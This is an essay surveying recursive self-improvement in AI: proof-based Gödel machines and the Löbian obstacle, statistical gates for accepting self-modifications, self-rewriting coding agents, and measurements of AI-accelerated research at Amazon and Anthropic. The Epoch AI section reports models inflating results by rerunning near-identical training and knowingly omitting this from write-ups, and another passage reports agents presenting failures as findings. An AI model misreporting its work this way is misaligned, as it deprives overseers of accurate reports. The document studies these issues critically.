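In every missed pair under the example's simple score, the old program never stops, but the axioms can't prove this. A record of the candidate's run always proves that it outputs 1. If the old program stops and outputs 0, every real improvement has a proof, but the machine can't always tell when to stop looking for one. For more demanding scores, such as whether a program stops on every possible input, the proof about the candidate may be missing as well.

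Schmidhuber's *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006) reported that nobody had built a practical Gödel machine. Zhang and colleagues find that more recent systems no longer require proof that a change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code but relies on external benchmarks to judge the results.

### Trusting a successor that uses the same axioms

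Proof-based designs have a further difficulty, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013 and called the Löbian obstacle. Suppose a system acts only when it can prove from its axioms *T* that an action serves its goal. It is considering building a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't predict all of the successor's actions, so it can't check each one. It therefore needs a general argument that the successor will do only what *T* proves to be good, and that whatever *T* proves is true.

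*T* can't supply the last step. Let □φ stand for "*T* proves φ". Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, says that if *T* proves □φ → φ ("if *T* proves φ, then φ is true"), then *T* already proves φ. The proof uses a self-referential sentence *L* that is equivalent to □*L* → φ:

1. If *T* proves *L*, then it proves □*L* → φ. It also proves □*L*, because it can check its own proof of *L*, and so it proves φ. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □*L* → □φ.
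2. By assumption, *T* also proves □φ → φ. Together these give □*L* → φ, which is equivalent to *L*. So *T* proves *L*.
3. *T* therefore proves □*L* as well, and from □*L* and □*L* → φ it proves φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, a consistent *T* can't prove □φ → φ, because it would then prove that 0 = 1. So *T* can't even prove that its own proofs will never lead to a contradiction, or that a successor relying on the same proofs can be trusted.

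One workaround is to give the first system stronger axioms, which include the assumption that everything its successor's axioms prove is true. Each successor must then use weaker axioms than its predecessor, so ten such assumptions are enough for only ten generations.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) proposes another approach, in which the successor thinks but does not act. The first system then has to approve only the successor's judgement about one action at a time. A self-modifying program could do something similar by making parts of its code impossible to rewrite.

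This suggests a simpler arrangement, in which people install a proof checker that no generation can change. The checker has to be sound, but the system doesn't need to prove that it is. Mathematicians similarly trust their usual axioms without being able to prove from them that the axioms are consistent. The obstacle returns if the system has to justify replacing the checker.

Researchers have also tried changing how the system reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can form self-referential sentences, and offers two logics that avoid the problem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers programs that estimate quantities from arguments and revise their estimates when given new arguments. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to apply to these programs, so one could perhaps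 trust its own future estimates, though nobody had proved this when the paper appeared.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem also doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses this to sketch theorems about agents that maximise expected reward. If the reward depends only on an agent's outward behaviour, an agent that chooses all its future actions at once has no reason to prefer modifying itself. But such an agent makes only one decision, so it never has to trust a later version of itself.

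Demski and colleagues' first theorem also assumes that when an agent makes its decisions one at a time, its separate choices never work against each other. They call this assumption unjustifiable and look for weaker ones. Their theorems give conditions for stability, meaning that an agent would leave itself unchanged, but they don't provide a way to recognise a better successor.

### Revising a program does not make it a different kind of computer

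Lu proves that a system can't escape these limits by rewriting itself many times. Suppose a system uses some source of answers *A* and may change any part of itself, including the part that proposes and judges changes. If the process always finishes and correctly answers some yes-or-no question for every input, then an ordinary program with access to *A* could answer that question too.

The proof treats the system's changing code as data. A single fixed program can read the current version, carry out its next step, store any changes, and continue until the system gives an answer. The number of rewrites doesn't matter, as long as the process eventually stops. So no amount of self-revision can solve the halting problem. To answer a question that no program with access to *A* can answer, the system would need another source whose answers no such program can compute.

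The theorem does not limit practical gains because it does not account for time or memory. Suppose a system has a slow but correct method for testing whether a number is prime. It could build a table of the answers for every number up to a million, then up to a billion, and so on. The range of numbers it could test instantly would grow without limit, even though the slow method could already test all of them. The theorem also does not limit how much better a system can become at finding useful programs.

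### Certifying general intelligence

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion from undecidability. It defines general intelligence relative to a set of tasks, their probabilities, a performance measure, and a budget of computation, memory and time. It then argues from Rice's theorem that no program can always tell whether an agent meets this definition, and concludes that any plan for recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" if the system has to certify its own generality or its successor's.

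The definition conflicts with the proof, because Rice's theorem applies to programs that may run without limit, while Majumdar considers only agents that stay within a fixed budget. Suppose there are 100 equally likely tasks, each agent gets a million steps per task, and an agent counts as general if it solves at least 90. A gate can run any agent on all 100 tasks and count the successes, so it always finishes and is always right. Moser and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that interact with an environment, provided the numbers of steps, actions and observations are finite and the gate can compute every probability and reward exactly.

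Undecidability can return if there are infinitely many tasks and the budget grows with the task. For example, an agent could fail task *n* exactly when some chosen program has stopped within *n* steps. Even then, a gate can usually estimate the agent's success rate closely enough. If the first 1,000 tasks account for 99.9% of the probability, running the agent on those determines its overall success rate to within 0.1 percentage points. Only agents within that margin of the required standard remain in doubt, and testing more tasks narrows the margin.

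Majumdar has a stronger argument that "general" has no precise meaning until somebody specifies the tasks. But recursive self-improvement doesn't require certifying that a system is general. The system's changes only have to make it better, often enough, at the work that leads to the next improvement, and Majumdar accepts that agents can improve on observed tasks and benchmarks.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a checker can verify the safety of one fixed, finite system at one moment, but that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate. This is too strong as a claim about every system. A theorem prover could keep rewriting its search methods and prove new theorems every year, while an unchangeable checker blocks any output without a valid proof. The prover would never print an unproved theorem, even though its behaviour kept changing. Gumbau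 Mezquita counts restrictions like this as a loss of generality, so the conclusion holds only for systems that are free to turn themselves into any program.

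## Accepting changes on the strength of tests

A gate that relies on tests instead of proofs can be perfect by a narrow standard. Moser and colleagues limit each program to *T* steps and consider only a fixed number of candidates, so a searcher that runs every candidate never misses an improvement in the measured score.

The candidate that is good only if rejected is not a problem here, because it runs out of time and scores zero. It has to run the searcher before it can answer, and the searcher takes more than *T* steps because it runs whole programs for up to *T* steps each.

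The guarantee covers only the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that raise this score at every step while performance without the time limit falls. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

| Updates so far | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
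| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow solution fast enough to score and breaks another that was already too slow to score, so the gate records the gain but not the loss. Nothing in the example tries to deceive the gate. An occasional test with a longer time limit would expose the decline, but nobody knows how fast such drift can grow if the source of the updates adapts to the schedule of those tests.

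### How large a test has to be

Exhaustive checking also assumes that the test includes every task that matters. Usually the tasks are only a sample, so luck affects the score. Suppose the old version solves 50% of all tasks and the new one 52%. A laboratory wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a version that is no better, and an 80% chance of accepting this one. The standard approximation for the number of independent tasks per version is

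*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.52 × 0.48)/0.02² ≈ 7,700

The measured gain has to exceed 1.645 standard errors to keep false acceptances at 5%, and the 0.842 is the extra margin needed for an 80% chance of success.

Coding experiments often use about 60 tasks. At that size, a real two-point improvement would pass this test only about 8% of the time, hardly more often than a worthless change. A new version would have to be about 22 points better to have an 80% chance of passing.

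Running both versions on the same tasks helps, because only the tasks where their results differ show which is better. If the new version alone solves 6% of tasks and the old one alone solves 4%, about 1,500 tasks are enough.

### Many candidates and one set of tasks

A laboratory that tests 100 worthless changes at the 5% level will accept about five of them. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each change must then pass at the 0.05% level, and the chance of accepting even one worthless change is at most 5%. Detecting the two-point improvement then requires about 21,000 tasks per version instead of 7,700.

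If nobody knows how many tests there will be, the *k*-th test can use a level of 5%/(*k*(*k* + 1)). The first test gets 2.5%, the next 0.83%, and the levels never add up to more than 5%.

Picking the version with the highest score also exaggerates progress. If 100 versions each solve exactly half of all tasks, and each is tested on its own random sample of 60 tasks, the best result will typically be about 66%. On new tasks, the winner will score about 50%.

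These corrections still work on a reused test set if the laboratory fixed the list of candidates in advance. But a self-improving system chooses later candidates based on earlier scores, and the scores reveal the answers. On a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a program could change one answer at a time and keep each change that raised its score. It would reach 100% within 1,000 trials without learning anything about other questions.

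One solution is to draw new tasks for every decision. Another is to restrict the candidates to a family chosen before anyone looks at the test. About 18,400 tasks are enough to measure one program's success rate to within a percentage point with 95% confidence. About 365,000 are enough to do so for every program in a family of 2¹⁰⁰ at once, and the system can then try any number of them in any order.

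### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

The best-known self-modifying agent of 2025 had a much looser rule. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with a single coding agent, made up of a frozen language model and a harness (the prompts, tools and code around the model). The first harness had one tool for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, an agent examined logs of its own benchmark runs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code.

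The system archived every new agent that ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. It picked the next parent at random, with better odds for agents that had higher scores and fewer working offspring. It tested new agents on 10 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which involve fixing problems in existing Python software, and then on 50 more. It tested the most promising agents on another 140.

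Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. The agents had learned to view files by line, replace individual strings, and have a model choose the best of several attempts. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their own parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have blocked this route.

When the original agent wrote all the changes, the gains soon tapered off. This suggests the improved agents were also better at making improvements, as recursive self-improvement requires.

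A high score is still a poor predictor of which agent will have the best descendants. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) measured how well the Darwin machine's scores predicted the best result among each agent's descendants. The correlations were 0.29 and 0.38 on two benchmarks, where 1 would be perfect prediction.

The Huxley machine instead pools the results of an agent and all its descendants, which biologists call a clade. Suppose every agent attempts 60 tasks. Agent A solves 30 and its two offspring solve 20 each, while agent B solves 24 and its offspring solve 33 and 36. A has the higher score, but B's clade solves 52% of its tasks and A's only 39%, so the Huxley machine is more likely to build on B. This measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with later success, excluding the results most closely tied to the outcome being predicted.

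With 800 task attempts each, the Huxley machine's best agent solved 56.7% of a 60-task test and the Darwin machine's solved 53.3%. Chance could easily produce this two-task difference. The difference in computing was larger, with the Huxley machine using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin machine using 1,231.

Later systems changed other parts of the process. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more evidence for each edit. Earlier agents usually studied one failed attempt, but these agents could compare their own attempts at several tasks, or compare their attempt at one task with that of an agent from another lineage. *Hyperagents* (2026) extended the Darwin machine beyond coding and made the procedure for producing modifications editable too.

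### Gains on other tasks

The agents improved less on other tasks than on the benchmark that guided their development:

| System | Benchmark used for selection | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin | SWE-bench Verified: 20.0% to 50.0% | Polyglot: 14.2% to 28.9% |
| Darwin | 50 Polyglot tasks: 14.0% to 38.0% | SWE-bench Verified: 20.0% to 24.5% |
| Huxley | SWE-bench Verified: 53.2% to 61.4% | Unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks: 34.8% to 40.1% |
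| Huxley, as run by Liu and colleagues | Polyglot subset: 50.8% to 77.9% | SWE-bench Pro: 16.7% to 13.3% |
| Mendel | Polyglot subset: 50.8% to 93.2% | SWE-bench Pro: 16.7% to 26.7% |

Polyglot is a set of programming exercises in several languages, and SWE-bench Pro has harder repairs in larger projects. Because the benchmarks differ in difficulty, a smaller gain on another benchmark doesn't necessarily mean the agent adapted too closely to the original one.

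A comparison within a single benchmark avoids this problem. The Darwin machine gained 16.5 points on all 225 Polyglot tasks, compared with 24 on the 50 tasks it used for selection. If the agents did as well on those 50 in the full test as they had during selection, they gained about 14 points on the other 175. In that case, roughly 40% of the apparent improvement was luck or specific to the selection tasks.

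Separate validation tasks reduce the problem but do not remove it. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) used them to choose between harnesses in 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Choosing this way raised the score on a separate, untouched test in 10 combinations and lowered it in 6. *TransHarness* (2026) found that gains on the original tasks can become losses on a new benchmark.

An average can also improve while performance on some tasks gets worse. In *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), all sixteen evolved agents gained some tasks and lost others they could do before. One became 5.2 points more reliable overall despite losing ten tasks. Most of the gains in reliability also made the agents more expensive to run.

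Selecting changes by score doesn't always have such side effects. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) found no sign that its agents' improvements exploited the score used for selection. The agents also cheated less on a separate set of programming tasks, although the selection score didn't measure cheating.

### Statistical certificates

None of these coding agents guarantees that an accepted change is an improvement. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule that provides such a guarantee by replacing the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical certificate. The system may use any data to find a candidate. It then freezes the old and new versions, sets a false-acceptance level α*ₖ* for the *k*-th test, and only afterwards draws the tasks used to decide whether to accept the new version.

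A valid certificate comes from a test that, in round *k*, accepts a non-improving candidate with probability at most α*ₖ*, whatever happened in earlier rounds. If these limits add up to at most δ over all rounds, the probability of ever accepting such a candidate is also at most δ, however many tests are run, because the chance that at least one test goes wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. With δ = 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is an improvement.

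The guarantee assumes that the score and the task distribution stay the same, that each test's evidence is valid despite the earlier selection, and that the system can't alter the evaluator or the record of past tests. It doesn't ensure that any candidate will pass.

In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) stresses the further difficulty that these agents check their statistics every round. Someone who repeats an ordinary 5% test after every task until it passes will eventually accept a candidate exactly as good as the old version.

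A betting method lets the gate check results repeatedly. The gate starts with an imaginary stake of 1. It multiplies the stake by 1.1 when only the new version solves a task and by 0.9 when only the old one does. If the new version is no better, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The gate can therefore accept as soon as the stake reaches 20, which takes 32 wins if there are no losses. For the tenth test in the schedule above, the stake would have to reach 2,200, which takes 81 wins without a loss.

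Wu and colleagues tested their rule on settings for numerical integration, in 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds. When eight comparisons were enough to accept a change, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one that wasn't an improvement. With certificates, no run did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the runs needed 8.9 times as many comparisons. Testing each change separately at the 5% level did just as well with less work, so the experiment supports careful testing more than it supports a shared error budget.

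They also trained an image classifier. One change won 3,941 comparisons and lost 954, so the gate accepted it. The next change had looked 0.4 points better during development, but it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate rejected it.

Sengupta built a similar gate for a coding agent but left it out of the live coding runs because it took too long. Sengupta also conjectures, without proof, that such guarantees survive when an agent generates its own data and evaluations.

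### A learner that enlarges its own hypothesis class

A self-modifying learner can also expand beyond the family of candidates for which a test set is safe to reuse. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies a learner that may change its own hypothesis class, the set of rules it could end up with after training. The learner makes a change whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, a number it calculates from limited data. Such a change can make the class too large for the learner to learn reliably from the available data. This mismatch between the criterion for accepting changes and the conditions for reliable learning is the **utility–learning tension**.

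In their example, the learner labels points on a line as positive or negative according to the sign of a polynomial, and it may keep raising the polynomial's degree. Raising the degree never worsens the best fit to the existing examples. By degree 19, the learner can match any labels on 20 points, even labels from coin flips, and its predictions for new points are then no better than guesses.

Their main theorem assumes independent examples from one fixed distribution and concerns the collection of all rules that any reachable version of the learner could use. The learner can reach any required accuracy and confidence with a number of examples that doesn't depend on the distribution if and only if this collection has a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately isn't enough. A learner that holds one rule at a time has a VC dimension of zero, but if it can rewrite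 that rule into any other, the collection's VC dimension is infinite.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore propose a gate with two conditions. The new class must lie within a family of limited VC dimension, fixed before anyone sees the validation data. The measured error must also fall by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest gap to expect between measured and true error for any rule in the family. The old and new measurements can each be off by up to ε, so the true error falls by at least τ. With high probability this holds for every accepted change, and the same validation data can be reused for all of them.

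The theorem is a worst-case result. Without a limit, no number of examples is enough for every distribution, but the learner may still do well on the one it faces. The proof that self-modification destroys learnability also assumes a utility that directly rewards a larger class. The two-condition gate prevents that only if the learner can't weaken the gate.

### How many steps a guarantee can cover

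A test-based gate can guarantee, with high probability, that each accepted change raises the average score on the kind of tasks the gate samples, under the time limit it uses. If every accepted change must also bring a minimum gain, the number of accepted changes is limited. For example, if a learner starts with a 30% error rate and the best rule in its family has a 10% error rate, it can make at most ten improvements of at least two percentage points each.

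Smaller improvements can continue for longer, but they require increasingly large tests. Under the schedule for an unknown number of tests, a two-point improvement needs about 9,800 tasks per version at the first test, 35,000 at the hundredth and 86,000 at the millionth. Wu and colleagues prove that if the strength of the evidence from each test has a fixed limit, the system will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes. In one of their calculations, with 512 observations per test, the chance of accepting a real improvement fell from 28.7% at the 5% level to 4.6% at the level for the tenth test.

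Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when repairs outweigh the damage they may do elsewhere. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and a change to its harness adds five points to the overall score by repairing failures. If results on the other 60% change by at most five points on average, the damage to the overall score is at most three points and the net gain is at least two. These guaranteed gains add up over successive updates.

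The rule treats the whole permitted change as a possible loss, so it can't approve changes near a perfect score. If the permitted change is two points and the total measurement error is three, approvals stop once the agent succeeds on about 95% of its tasks. Measuring each candidate's actual losses allows further progress, but confirming smaller gains can require more and more testing.

If the tasks change, Cai and colleagues subtract the accumulated shift from the guaranteed gain. When a new kind of task grows from nothing to 20% of users' tasks, the guarantee must allow for a loss of up to 20 points, which would cancel ten guaranteed gains of two points each.

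## What AI research loops draw from outside

AI agents now do part of the research that produces better models, and published accounts of this work show what it draws from outside. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), a detailed account from Amazon of a complete loop, describes agents that spent several weeks post-training a model with 30 billion parameters to solve the logic puzzles in a public Nvidia competition. In post-training, developers take a model that has already learned from a large collection of text and train it further for particular skills.

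### A loop that trained a 30-billion-parameter model

In each round, eight identical coding agents received the same starting model and the same training code. One repeated the standard recipe to show how much scores vary by chance. Each of the others changed something different, such as the mixture of training data or the training schedule, and then trained and tested a model. Another agent collected the results and looked up the competition's leaderboard, and a further one rewrote the instructions for the next round. Nobody intervened between the initial setup and the final submission, but the loop still depended on many outside inputs:

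| Input | What the loop received |
|---|---|
| Work by people | Tested code for preparing data, training and evaluation; fixed rules for revising the search |
| Existing data | Nvidia's trained Nemotron model, the competition's puzzles, and whatever the coding agents had learned in their own training |
| New experiments | Training runs by eight agents in each of four rounds |
| Compute | Clusters of Nvidia H200 processors for several weeks |
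| External scores | The competition's public leaderboard |

People had also redesigned the loop itself. In an earlier version, agents had specialised jobs and built on one another's unfinished work, like a human research team. That design worked badly, so Shi and colleagues switched to identical agents that start afresh every round.

The best scores after each round were:

| Round | Internal development score | Leaderboard score |
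|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The top human entry scored 0.87, so the loop closed six-sevenths of the gap between the starting recipe and the best human result. The loop ranked 8th of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026.

In the third round, the agents raised the development score to record highs, especially by training on equation puzzles, where the model looked weakest. Its score on those puzzles rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When a further experiment gave the equation puzzles less weight, the model got worse at them on the development test, but the leaderboard score did not fall. The instructions for the fourth round therefore called for changes that might lower the development score but raise the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the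 types of puzzle.

Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That is somewhat generous, since the human-written rules already gave the leaderboard priority and treated any gap between the two scores as a warning. The agents did work out which puzzles were misleading them and what to try instead, but they needed an outside score to do it.

That score contained very little information. A number between 0 and 1 with two decimals has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits. If each of the eight agents had submitted one model per round, the leaderboard would have returned at most 213 bits over the whole campaign. The starting model and the puzzles supplied far more, but the agents couldn't learn from them that the development score had stopped being useful.

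The final result comes from the same leaderboard that guided the search, so some of the gain may be luck or adaptation to that test. Shi and colleagues ran only one campaign with a human comparison. They also applied the system to models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but the competition had no human entries at those sizes.

Reliable measurement appears to have been the scarce input, although this is an inference. The agents had plenty of recipes to try, but by the second round chance variation between training runs was large enough to hide small gains. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, a one-point difference between two recipes exceeds two standard errors only after about eight runs of each. Comparing two recipes would then take as many runs as two rounds, if each agent made one run per round.

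*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) builds a similar outside check into every step. Its loop changes the score that guides it whenever progress stalls, but it also measures every version against a fixed original target. It keeps a change that improves either score, provided the score on the original target doesn't fall by more than a small tolerance.

### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

A much larger loop produces new versions of Anthropic's model Claude. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first look at this loop by outsiders with extensive access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees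 and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. It compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025:

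| Estimate | Current rate as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Capabilities index, main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

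METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra speed, research without AI's contribution would now run at 1.2 times the old rate, and AI multiplies that rate by about 1.67. METR thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025.

The public can't check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

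A disagreement between METR and Anthropic shows how much the wording of a summary can matter. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet sped up its research "by a factor of 2". The private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but the private version also called a speedup of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

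METR's design is strong because it studies a real laboratory over many months, including models that the public can't use. But METR had no comparable lab doing the same research without AI, so the 80% is a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to research whose value is hard to score.

The assessment doesn't identify which input is now scarce. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis. AI labour apparently raised the pace of progress without faster growth in compute, which suggests that a shortage of research labour had been holding progress back. A doubling of the pace is too small to settle how far labour can replace compute, because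 even pessimistic estimates of that substitution allow nearly as much.

### Anthropic's figures for work led by Claude

Anthropic has also published measures of how much of its work Claude does. According to an Anthropic essay cited by Chen and colleagues, Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026. Infobae, reporting on an October 2026 securities filing, wrote that Claude's share of code contributions was over 90% in September and that the code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

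In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind these estimates, so the figures depend on those models' judgment, including how they distinguish leading from helping.

Neither share measures a speedup. In a discussion of a LessWrong post by METR's Thomas Kwa, a commenter considers engineers who spent half their time on work other than coding. If every line of code still needed as much of that other work, even instant coding could at most double their output. A 45-fold increase in output therefore means that each line now gets much less of it. Another commenter suggests this is because teams can test many more product ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before.

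The research that Claude leads, 26% of the total, also can't fully account for METR's estimate. If people still led as much research as before, at the old pace, Claude's share would make the total 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as large. METR's figures imply that AI contributes a factor of about 1.67. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the difference suggests that AI also speeds up projects that people lead.

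Asking employees how much AI helps them is even less informative. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May, it found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were broad, and people have difficulty judging such effects.

### Asking agents to invent something

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether AI could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The published method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper on this method. Each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, but had no internet access.

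GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for running time and excluded improper gains. Epoch AI's figure for Fable 5 is 2%, and Owen and Bye conclude that its technique did not improve performance.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and reporting the best ones. The models' working notes show that they knew this would make their methods look better than they were. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only briefly in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them.

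Two newer models had probably learned about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra achieved the best score of any model by partly reimplementing it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper's score. This suggests that implementing ideas was an obstacle, as well as coming up with them.

The test has a clear standard for success, and the models that had not seen the paper couldn't copy the answer. But it covers only one invention and compares the models with a human success. Most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably also fail to match a method that was good enough to publish. The test shows that these models could not reliably produce that invention when asked, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

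In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used expert judgement instead of a score. They took the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, one on the personas of language models and one on detecting changes in tabular data. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU time to write its own paper on each question. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

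They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without human engineering help. But they tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked datasets, dropped them too soon and presented the failures as findings. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

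More money or time would probably not have helped, because both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They seem to have lacked judgement about which ideas deserved a better test. Kirgis and colleagues found that AI reviewers had raised many of the authors' objections beforehand, and that the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This might mean models can already recognise good research better than they can produce it. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked equally perceptive.

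Two papers are also a very small sample. An agent that wrote acceptable papers half the time would fail both times in a quarter of such studies. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly the same mistakes, so a fault in the original setup is a less likely explanation.

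*Into the Unknown* (2026), a larger test, supports the same conclusion. Scientists chose the direction for a follow-up to an existing paper, and agents had to do the research and write it up. None of the 135 submissions from nine agents met all three of the benchmark's conditions, so agents evidently need help with more than choosing a direction.

These failures don't contradict METR's estimate. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research and how much on steady work on well-defined measures. If most of it comes from the steady work, agents that can't write a good paper could still double a laboratory's pace. The models in both tests were also older than the best available by the end of 2026, and Owen and Bye describe recent progress as exceptionally fast.

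### Whether outside help rules out self-improvement

All this work depends on people, chips and outside scores, so none of it is self-improvement if "self" means that nothing may enter the system. By that standard, a carpenter who learns from books and practises on bought timber has not improved by their own efforts either.

Chen and colleagues use a less demanding definition, which requires only that a system help produce a version of itself or its outputs that some evaluator rates as better. They treat human involvement as a separate question. People may review each change, audit changes that an automatic signal has approved, or leave the whole process to the system. Chen and colleagues call the last arrangement a closed loop, but it can still receive data and scores from outside. Amazon's loop was closed in this sense between its setup and the final submission.

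A system can take part in its own improvement without that improvement being recursive. A more useful test is to keep the outside inputs the same, have the earlier version of the system make the next improvement, and see whether that takes longer. The Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents passed a version of this test, since progress slowed when the original agent wrote all the changes.

Shi and colleagues have not shown that Amazon's loop would pass. Every round began with the original Nemotron model, and the improved versions did none of the research. Only the search instructions carried over between rounds, and the researchers report no comparison with a loop whose instructions stayed the same. The results show that agents can improve another model, which is one necessary part of recursive self-improvement.

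At Anthropic, Claude helps build later versions of Claude. Nobody can repeat the year's research with the older models, so METR's 80% is in effect an estimate of how this test would turn out. If it is roughly right, the improvement is already recursive to some extent, even though people still supervise the work and Anthropic still buys the chips.

Outside inputs can still determine how far the feedback goes. If AI only gets faster at its own tasks, the work people still have to do limits progress, as in Tadepalli's model. Chen and colleagues think the main bottleneck of this kind is choosing research directions, which they divide into two problems. One is telling whether a direction has succeeded, which better evaluators could help with. The other is deciding what is worth evaluating, which a more reliable evaluator doesn't solve.
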